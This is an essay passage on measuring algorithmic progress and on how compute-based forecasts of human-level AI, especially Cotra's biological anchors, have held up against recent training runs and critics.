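Effective compute puts training runs from different years on one scale. If a new method matches an old one's performance with a tenth of the FLOP, each FLOP spent on the new method counts as ten. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) considers how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. It estimates that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold over that time and that algorithms became 25 times as efficient, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold.

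A requirement of $C_0$ FLOP with the algorithms of year $Y_0$ then shrinks to

$$C(Y) = \frac{C_0}{g^{\,Y-Y_0}}$$

in year $Y$, where $g$ is the yearly gain in efficiency. To measure $g$, researchers compare how much compute old and new methods take to reach the same performance.

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier whose five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1 percent of test images. They retrained the later networks, mostly with public code and its suggested settings, and counted the FLOP each one needed to reach that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as much compute on each pass. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain in efficiency each year.

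The result is sensitive to small choices. A smoother schedule for reducing the learning rate often raised the measured gains by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

The measured rate of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy target makes algorithmic gains look small, because old methods can reach it with a little more compute. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the progress is attributed to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the compute needed for image classifiers halves about every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 3.6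 to 25 months. It gives the low target in the earlier study, AlexNet's score, as one reason that study found a slower rate. Human-level AI is a much harder target than any of these, so the rates measured on them may not apply to it.

### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They didn't retrain the models. Instead, they fitted a version of the Hoffmann scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year:

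$$L = \frac{A}{\left(N e^{a(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(D e^{b(Y-Y_0)}\right)^{\beta}}$$

Ho and colleagues left out the constant $E$ because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data. Training compute is about $6ND$, so better algorithms multiply effective compute by $e^{a+b}$ each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain in effective compute each year, which people usually round to 3.

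Ho and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, or about 3-fold a year. But they note that they did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. Their formula also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than they estimate, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

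*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates the gain from benchmark scores, using the combined capability score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score is $k \log F + b$, where $F$ is its training compute and $b$ is the quality of its algorithms. Models in one family share the same algorithms, so comparing them gives $k$. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, $k$ averaged 0.168. Among the leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

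$$g = e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6.$$

The estimate depends heavily on $k$, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a 4-fold gain per year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Including the statistical uncertainty within each family, the range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

The highest figures are in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a given score on an index of ten benchmarks, the analysis takes the first model to reach it and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, then fits a line through their compute over time. For models from 2023 to 2025, the median reduction in compute across score levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

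The estimates for individual score levels ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. One reason is that the first model to reach a level may have been trained inefficiently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out about a week after Grok 3 and reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute, but algorithms had not improved tenfold in that week. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44-fold a year and leaves the median at 16-fold.

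| Estimate | Models compared | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | none given |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | image classifiers | 2.5 | 1.4 to 10 |
| Ho and colleagues | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | language models, by time horizon | 3.5 | 1.9 to 37 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | language models, by benchmark score | 6 | 1 to 50 |
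| MIRI | cheapest language model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | overall guess 20, from 2 to 200 |

### Why the rates differ

The estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues considered only pretraining, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's figures also include gains from post-training, which turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or problem solver.

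MIRI's figures measure catch-up, which is how quickly other developers can reproduce a capability with less compute once someone has demonstrated it. Those developers can use the first model to generate training data, or train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the language model BERT and was trained with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. But the 3 percent leaves out the compute used to train BERT itself, which DistilBERT needed in order to exist.

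The first human-level system will have no human-level model to learn from, so the relevant rate of algorithmic progress is the one at the frontier, where better algorithms make new capabilities possible. That rate is harder to measure, because measuring it means estimating what old algorithms would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave them.

Better data may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. The language models GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the two would differ by a factor of about a million, but their designs don't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain came from cleaner, more targeted and often synthetic data. The statistical methods can't separate the effects of better data and better algorithms. This matters for human-level AI because data that prepares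 a model for benchmark questions may help it less with the rest of a job.

The gains may also depend on how much compute a developer uses. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They compared modern transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, which transformers replaced. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one that takes more compute.

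Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the better balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues found accounts for another factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. Most of the other changes gave less than a twofold gain each, and their effects overlapped. Individual gains that would multiply to 21.7-fold gave only 7.9-fold when combined.

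Any estimate based on 2020 algorithms, such as Cotra's, already includes the 352-fold gain, because GPT-3 was a transformer. The rest of the 3,360-fold total is less than tenfold, or about 1.5-fold a year if spread over 2017 to 2023. That rate is probably too low, because it excludes most improvements in data and post-training.

But innovations that help more at larger scales could save far more compute on a run of $10^{34}$ FLOP than on any run so far. The experiments can't show how much, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and even the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude.

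The Epoch AI newsletter, written by someone who also worked on the 2024 study, gives a guess of about 10-fold a year for the total gain including post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It also makes a simpler comparison, which implies a lower gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on the MMLU exam questions.

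### Six years of progress

Suppose human-level AI needed $10^{34}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The table shows how much it would need in 2026 at different rates of progress. The lowest rate is roughly the one Cotra assumed.

| Gain per year | Gain over six years | Requirement in 2026 (FLOP) | Compared with Grok 4's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.8 | $2 \times 10^{33}$ | 4 million times |
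| 3 | 730 | $1.4 \times 10^{31}$ | 27,000 times |
| 6 | 47,000 | $2 \times 10^{29}$ | 400 times |
| 10 | 1 million | $10^{28}$ | 20 times |
| 16 | 17 million | $6 \times 10^{26}$ | about the same |
| 60 | 47 billion | $2 \times 10^{23}$ | less than a thousandth |

Because the yearly rate compounds, raising it from 1.3-fold to 6-fold lowers the 2026 requirement by four orders of magnitude, which is as wide as Carlsmith's whole range for the brain's FLOP/s. Catch-up rates don't belong in this calculation, because the one in the bottom row implies that a training run smaller than GPT-3's would now be enough for human-level AI.

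The middle rows are more plausible, but they apply a rate measured on small or medium-sized runs to runs far larger than any so far. They also depend on progress on benchmarks and text prediction carrying over to everything a skilled human can do.

### Trading training for thinking

Some of the measured fall in training compute comes from shifting compute from training to run time. The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to use because it wrote many more tokens before answering.

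Developers had traded training for run-time compute in simpler ways before that. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, studied several techniques. One is to have a model reason step by step, which uses more compute for each question but can make up for less training. Another makes the opposite trade by removing parts of a trained network so that it needs less compute to run. Their rule of thumb, quoted in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, is that each technique can cut either training or run-time compute by about a factor of ten in exchange for using more of the other.

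One simple way to use more compute at run time is to make many attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time and its attempts are independent, it needs about 230 attempts for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. This works well if a computer can check the answers, as with a program that must pass a set of tests. It works much less well for a business plan, because someone has to pick a good plan out of the 230.

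How much compute a developer should spend on training depends on how much people will use the model. Suppose that cutting training compute $T$ tenfold raises total run-time compute $R$ tenfold, so that $T \times R$ stays constant. The sum $T + R$ is then smallest when the two are equal. More use raises $R$, so a developer who expects heavy use should train more than one who plans to run the system only for a few research projects, even if both have the same algorithms and the same target.

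### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, reasoning models learn to use run-time compute well through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer or another model can score. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from roughly 10 times more training compute. Reasoning models also take much more compute to run than ordinary models.

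Scaling up post-training can make the best model in a series smaller than the one before it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, because OpenAI had concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. According to *Transformer*, following the earlier trend would have meant $10^{27}$ FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5. Someone who tracked capability by training compute alone would have expected GPT-5 to be less capable than GPT-4.5.

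Reinforcement learning still takes compute. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP to generate each token of an attempt and about $6N$ to learn from it, or $8N$ in total. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data, which takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If it then makes 100 attempts at each of a million problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, reinforcement learning adds

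$$8 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{6} \times 100 \times 10^{4} = 8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP},$$

or 13 percent of the pretraining compute. If the problems become harder and each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the figure rises to $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, more than pretraining. A model that gets a single reward at the end of each attempt also learns from the same number of rewards as before, at ten times the cost. Cotra's long effective horizons could become expensive again in this way, even for a model that learned most of what it knows one token at a time.

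Little is publicly known about how much compute developers use for reinforcement learning. MIRI guessed that all post-training took less than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining for nearly all the models in its analysis, which came out before October 2025. It named Grok 4 as a model that used a lot of compute for post-training, and gave no detailed argument for the guess. Epoch AI wrote in its newsletter that there is too little public data on post-training to work out a trend. People outside the companies therefore cannot tell how much of the recent progress came from more efficient learning and how much from compute that the usual estimates leave out.

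### How many copies the training hardware could run

Once training ends, a developer can use the same hardware to run copies of the model. If training takes $C$ FLOP over $t$ seconds and each copy needs $r$ FLOP/s, the number of copies is

$$\text{copies} = \frac{C}{t \times r}.$$

Running one copy of GPT-3 at the speed of human speech takes about $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ FLOP/s. The thousand A100 chips that could train GPT-3 in 40 days could simultaneously run about 77,000 copies at that speed.

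The next table applies this to a hypothetical human-level system. It starts from $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP of training, which is the requirement if progress is sixfold a year, and a brain-like $10^{15}$ FLOP/s to run each copy. It assumes that training takes 100 days and that each tenfold cut in training compute multiplies the compute needed to run a copy by ten.

| Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP/s per copy | Copies on the training hardware |
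|---|---|---|
| $2 \times 10^{30}$ | $10^{14}$ | 2.3 billion |
| $2 \times 10^{29}$ | $10^{15}$ | 23 million |
| $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $10^{16}$ | 230,000 |
| $2 \times 10^{27}$ | $10^{17}$ | 2,300 |

All four rows describe the same ability, but their training compute spans a factor of a thousand. Each tenfold cut in training compute reduces the number of copies by a factor of a hundred, because there is a tenth as much hardware and each copy needs ten times as much of it. At 2020 chip prices, the hardware for one copy would cost about 40 cents an hour in the top row and 400 dollars an hour in the bottom one. The bottom row needs only four times Grok 4's training compute, but reaching it requires two successive tenfold reductions from the starting point, and the techniques may not combine that well.

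Real systems would run fewer than 23 million copies, because generating text uses chips less efficiently than training does. Boaz's hundredfold allowance for this would cut the number to 230,000. Better algorithms raise it again. The full version of MIRI's post cites an estimate that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold a year from algorithms alone, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

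The number of copies also affects how capable each one has to be. *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* argues that AI will contribute more to AI research than people do before a token of its output is worth as much as a second of a human researcher's thought. By the time a token was worth that much, there would be enough copies to do far more research than all human researchers together. The argument assumes that the work divides well among many weaker systems. A million mediocre mathematicians can check many cases, but they might never find the idea that one very good mathematician would have.

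## How the estimates have held up

An estimate is too low for developers' methods if they use that much compute and still fall short of human-level AI, and too high if they get there with far less. Training runs are now large enough to test the lowest estimates in this way, but most of the others call for far more compute than any run has used.

### Each estimate beside the largest known run

The table divides each estimate by the training compute of Grok 4, $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is still the largest publicly known. A result below 1 means that Grok 4 used more compute than the estimate. The last column also accounts for Grok 4's better algorithms, assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. This adjustment covers five years of progress for estimates based on 2020 algorithms, three for those based on 2022 algorithms (including Davidson's, as given in his interactive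 model), and two for the one based on GPT-4.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4 | Multiple after crediting better algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of a human brain | $10^{24}$ | 0.002 | no base year |
| Cotra's lifetime anchor | $10^{28}$ | 20 | 0.08 |
| Paper-length text that passes a human judge (2024 refit) | $5 \times 10^{28}$ | 100 | 4 |
| A thousand generations of a thousand simulated agents | $10^{30}$ | 2,000 | no base year |
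| Short-horizon network | $10^{31}$ | 20,000 | 80 |
| Direct Approach, central values after Epoch AI's adjustment | $5 \times 10^{31}$ | 100,000 | 4,000 |
| Davidson, 20 percent of cognitive tasks | $10^{32}$ | 200,000 | 7,000 |
| One-month time horizon on software tasks | $6 \times 10^{32}$ | 1 million | 130,000 |
| Genome anchor | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 6 million | 25,000 |
| Medium-horizon network | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 60 million | 250,000 |
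| Davidson, all cognitive tasks | $10^{36}$ | 2 billion | 70 million |
| Long-horizon network | $10^{38}$ | 200 billion | 800 million |
| Evolution anchor | $10^{41}$ | 200 trillion | 800 billion |

The strongest systems of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have no public compute figures. If the largest run of 2026 followed the earlier trend and used about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, every number in the last column would fall by a factor of 15, and the short-horizon estimate would be five times larger than the run. If progress were also sixfold a year instead of threefold, the run would have passed that estimate by a factor of 12. So people outside the companies can't tell whether anyone has reached the short-horizon estimate.

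Summaries of Cotra's report also differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives $10^{30}$, $10^{33}$ and $10^{36}$ FLOP for the three horizons, 10 to 100 times lower than the medians in the table. On those figures, the hypothetical 2026 run would have passed the short-horizon estimate even with threefold progress.

### What the strongest systems can do

The clearest evidence comes from software. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes AI systems that often complete very large software engineering (SWE) projects when the results are easy and cheap to check. For projects of this kind that were reasonably difficult but didn't need many new ideas, Redwood expected that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time, even on projects that would take a person years or decades. For 90 percent success,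 it expected the limit to be closer to hours or days of human work.

That gap matters for deciding whether a system is human-level. An employee who finishes half of their projects and can be trusted with only a day's work at a time is useful, but few companies would leave them unsupervised. The AI Futures Project uses a stricter test, called the Automated Coder. A system passes if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, the group was still forecasting when such a system would arrive.

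People also disagree about what would count as human-level AI. In the discussion of Alexander's 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten, one reader argued that language models are already general, because ten or twenty years ago anyone would have called a program general if it could write poetry, describe images and write code. Another replied that people had since redefined "AGI" to mean at least human-level. A third doubted that "as smart as humans" would ever describe a machine, because existing systems are far better than people at some things and far worse at others.

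The first reader has a point about generality, but breadth alone doesn't meet a definition that requires nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled human. The third reader's objection is harder to answer. If a system's strengths and weaknesses stay this uneven, it could transform software engineering and still fail the definition because a few tasks remain too hard for it.

### Which estimates are under strain

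If no existing system is human-level, the plain lifetime sum is far too low for current methods, since Grok 4 used 500 times as much compute. Cotra's lifetime anchor also looks less plausible, even though it allows for 10,000 times the plain sum. But its distribution is so wide that passing the median by a factor of 12 still leaves a good deal of probability on higher values. Byrnes's version can't be tested this way, because it assumes a learning algorithm that nobody has found yet.

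The lowest of the text-based estimates, $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, is the next to be tested. The hypothetical 2026 run would use about four times that much compute. If a model that size could write papers that fooled human judges but couldn't do research, the inference from human-like text to competence would be wrong. If it could do neither, the scaling law or the guess about how slowly people notice errors would be wrong. Nobody has published the experiment that would distinguish these cases.

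Extrapolating from METR's tasks gave $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP for a one-month time horizon with GPT-4's algorithms. Grok 4's training compute is well below that, even after adjusting for algorithmic progress since GPT-4. If systems can already complete month-long projects of the kind Redwood's forecast describes, the estimate is much too high for those projects. This is probably because a system can test and fix its work as it goes, so a long project isn't necessarily a hard one. The estimate might still be right for work that is difficult to check.

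No evidence so far can show that the medium-horizon estimate, or any higher one, is too low, but building human-level AI with much less compute could show that they are too high. Someone who thinks the best systems of 2026 are already human-level would say that this has happened, and that the medium-horizon estimate was too high by a factor of at least 16,000 if the largest run was the size guessed above. Whether events have refuted Cotra's central hypothesis or haven't yet tested it therefore depends on the definition of human-level AI.

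### How Cotra changed her mind

Cotra's 2020 report gave a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent.

Only some of her reasons concerned the amount of compute. The most important reason was that she had lowered the target. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because those systems could then help build more capable ones. If people would take ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI developers that worked ten times as fast could do it in one.

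She expected this narrower job to need a smaller model and shorter training horizons. There is a great deal of code to learn from, and most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, while a paper on a biology experiment leaves out much of the thought and trial and error behind it. She had come to doubt that the first transformative models would need to learn new skills efficiently, but she hadn't found evidence that training a model to do so would take less compute than she had thought.

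One reader objected that AI researchers are often short of both people and compute for experiments. If so, automating their work would speed up research by less than she assumed, and her lower target might not be enough for transformative AI.

Cotra also gave explicit weight to a hypothesis she called "GPT-N", a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain and trained mostly on predicting text. Her short-horizon estimate of $10^{31}$ FLOP had assumed about 32 subjective seconds per data point, while a language model needs about one. Dividing by 32 gives $3 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. After adjusting for better algorithms, Grok 4's training compute is within a factor of three of this. GPT-N is the only version of her neural network anchors that training runs have nearly reached.

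Other changes affected the cost but not the number of FLOP. She found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of $2.5 \times 2.5 \times 1.5$, or nearly ten, which brings the date forward. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues moved the date back. A more efficient way to train models makes AI arrive later if the size of the model is fixed by comparison with the brain, though some readers found this odd.

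She acknowledged biases in both directions. Changing her estimate a lot would make her earlier work look worse, which was a reason to update too slowly. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. A reader on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that by her own account, most of the update came from thinking and talking to people rather than from events. The update is therefore weak evidence that the original compute estimate was wrong.

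In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the end of the year on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10 percent chance that AI would do nearly all AI research and development, a 5 percent chance that it would outperform top human experts across the board, and a 2.5 percent chance that it could sustain itself without people. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) on the same blog, she considered her January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

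The 10 percent is close to the figure in her 2022 update, which gave about a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2026, with automated AI research as the target. She soon thought that date might be a year or two early. Her near-term forecast has changed less than the twelve-year shift in her median suggests.

### Growth rates and the 2030 date

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes most of the error in Cotra's original date to her estimate of how fast effective compute would grow. In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with trends Epoch AI had since measured, and Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra's forecast too. By Alexander's account, both forecasts had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the forecast 1.3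 times. He reports that the corrected model gives a date of 2030.

Alexander's review gives 3.6 as both the forecast growth in effective compute and the measured growth in physical compute. This may be a coincidence. Davidson's original settings implied about 2.5-fold growth in effective compute, so the forecast may have been further off than Alexander says.

A short calculation shows why the growth rate matters so much. If the largest run uses $C_0$ FLOP today and effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, reaching a requirement of $C$ takes

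$$t = \frac{\log_{10}(C/C_0)}{\log_{10} g}\ \text{years}.$$

The medium-horizon estimate of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP is eleven orders of magnitude more than the $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Training compute would take about 20 years to grow that much at 3.6-fold a year, and about 11 years, until 2031, at 10.7-fold a year. Cotra's date was later than 2040 because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025.

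The same formula shows that an arrival date is weak evidence about the compute requirement. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only about a year. Human-level AI arriving in 2030 would fit a requirement of $10^{34}$ effective FLOP, but a forecaster could also get the year right with the wrong requirement and a compensating error in the growth rate.

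When Crox corrected only the growth rates in Davidson's model, full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, he also cut the training requirement from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. He guessed that the systems of 2024 could do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, at roughly $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to all tasks takes six more orders of magnitude. He admitted that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to ground in data. His conservative case assumed 1 percent and a gap of eight orders of magnitude, which gave a requirement of $10^{35}$ FLOP.

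Measurements of algorithms and spending therefore support the corrected growth rates, but the lower compute requirement depends on a guess about how much work AI could already do. Neither the measurements nor the guess tests Cotra's estimates of the brain's computation and of horizon length.

Some critics spotted the weak input early, including the blogger nostalgebraist, who mentioned in passing that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress depended on a single paper about image classifiers. That forecast turned out to contain the largest error. The blogger's main argument was that Cotra's model mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law, the steady fall in the cost of computing, would continue, since enough years of cheaper chips would make even rerunning evolution affordable. Alexander replies that every forecast has background assumptions and that her model was still useful for turning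 them into a date. Moore's law also turned out to matter less than spending and algorithms.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, similarly criticized Cotra for treating the rates of progress in hardware and algorithms as fixed numbers, although both were uncertain and could change over time. This made her distribution too narrow, and it gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of 2026.

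A reader of Astral Codex Ten suspected that if Cotra had used the right rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander thinks this is unlikely, because only one study of the rate was available when she wrote. The reader answered that her 2022 update changed about five other things, so she had room to reach an earlier date. Her report doesn't show who is right, because a sincere researcher and one influenced by colleagues' expectations could have made the same choices.

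### Whether brains say anything about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, which Astral Codex Ten quotes. He recalled Moravec's 1988 prediction that computers would match the brain by 2010. Computers reached the predicted speed two years early, but human-level AI didn't follow.

Cotra can answer that Moravec left out the compute needed for training. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with the brain was itself a mistake. A brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. This inference is obviously absurd because people know how differently cells and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, and he argued that this ignorance is no reason to expect the two amounts to be similar.

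Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that he would take an estimate based on watts seriously if the evidence for it were as good as the evidence for one based on computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, not counting waste. Machines would have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use, and starting to see and recognize speech at about that point. There would also have to be no better measure. He thought computation met these conditions and power didn't.

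This is a good reason to measure progress in FLOP, but a weaker reason to expect human-level AI to compute at about the brain's rate. AI could improve steadily with compute and still need a thousand times more than a brain, or a thousand times less, to reach human level. Newer forecasts avoid this problem. For example, AI Futures Project sets its compute requirement for the Automated Coder using METR's time horizons instead of biology, though it is uncertain whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty.

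Yudkowsky also argued that researchers will reach human-level AI by a different route, not by making the methods of 2020 need less compute. He calculated that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implied only about a fiftyfold gain in efficiency since 2006. If so, researchers could have matched any AI system of 2021 using the methods of 2006 and fifty times the compute, which he considered plainly false.

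Mark Xu, replying to a similar objection, suggested that every algorithm has a range within which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. In Paul Christiano's example from chess, a team with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of the winner's compute, while a team with modern hardware could have won for less than a thousandth of the cost. Hardware therefore looks more important for reaching the 1995 level of play, but software looks more important for reaching the 2015 level, because the old programs basically can't be scaled up that far.

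This is a serious problem for any estimate of required compute that assumes a past year's algorithms. If the methods of 2020 could not reach human-level AI with any realistic amount of compute, just as the chess programs of 1995 could not reach the level of play of 2015, the estimate would describe a training run that could never work, and dividing it by later gains in efficiency would be meaningless. Cotra allowed for something like this by giving a 10 percent chance to requirements above the evolution anchor.

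Yudkowsky expected new methods to arrive before Cotra's date. Karnofsky thought a change that large was possible but saw no reason to be confident of it by 2040, since neural networks had led the field for a decade. Alexander judges on Astral Codex Ten that no such change had come by February 2026. He counts reasoning models as a shift within the existing trend. Critics answer that they are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they let capability grow without a matching increase in training compute. Others reply that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person. Cotra's model had no input for compute used at run time, so it couldn't have predicted the gain from reasoning models.

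### Averages, and an adjustment that never ages

Alexander defends Cotra's weighted average by arguing that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Removing them barely changes the result, which stays near the medium-horizon network. He is right about the arithmetic, because neither anchor has much weight and a median doesn't depend on how far away the extremes are.

Critics reply that Cotra's anchors are rival theories, at most one of which can be right. Averaging reduces random error in repeated measurements of one quantity, as when five people pace out the same field, but averaging rival theories expresses doubt about which one is right. That helps only if the right answer is somewhere among them. If the reasoning behind the evolution anchor can't be trusted, removing its result doesn't make the same kind of reasoning more reliable for the anchors in the middle.

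I would be unfair to dismiss every anchor on these grounds.

 The neural network anchors use measured scaling laws, which the evolution anchor doesn't, so they can be partly sound even if it is worthless.

David Schneider-Joseph raised a more specific objection, which Alexander repeated in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how inefficient AI would be relative to the brain by drawing on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. These suggested that human designs were worse by about 2.5 orders of magnitude, give or take one. But most of the comparisons had little to do with the AI algorithms of 2020, so someone using them in 2000 or 2040 would have reached nearly the same figure.

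That conflicts with the next step, in which the requirement falls every year from a 2020 starting point. Suppose someone had made the same estimate in 2000 and halved it every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. By 2020 it would have fallen by a factor of 256, but a new estimate made that year would have started at the original value again. Alexander asked whether everyone had missed this problem. It affects only the efficiency adjustment, because Cotra took her data requirements from models that existed in 2020.

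It might also help explain what Yudkowsky calls Platt's law, that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years away. Cotra's forecast of 2052 was 32 years away when she made it. But the evidence for the law is weak. When Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past predictions, it matched the law poorly until he left out those later than 2100, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead.

### How the errors combine

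Multiplying rough guesses can work surprisingly well, because some will be too high and others too low. If five independent inputs are each off by a factor of 2, the typical error in the product is

$$\sqrt{5} \times \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.67\ \text{orders of magnitude},$$

or a factor of about 4.7. Even if all five are wrong in the same direction, the product is off by only a factor of 32.

One very bad input removes this advantage. If four inputs are off by a factor of 2 and the fifth by a factor of a million, the typical error is

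$$\sqrt{6^2 + 4 \times 0.30^2} \approx 6.03\ \text{orders of magnitude}.$$

The four good guesses add only about 7 percent to the millionfold error, and improving them would be a waste of time.

A small error in a yearly rate can also compound into a large one. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year and a forecast uses 1.3-fold, it is off by a factor of 65 after five years and more than 4,000 after ten.

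Cotra's neural network estimate has three large sources of error. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing rate contributes 3.6 orders of magnitude in each direction, the horizon length 4.5, and the scaling exponent about 2. If these are independent, they combine to about 6.1 orders of magnitude in each direction. Knowing the brain's rate exactly would reduce the total only to 4.9, and knowing the horizon length exactly would reduce it to 4.1.
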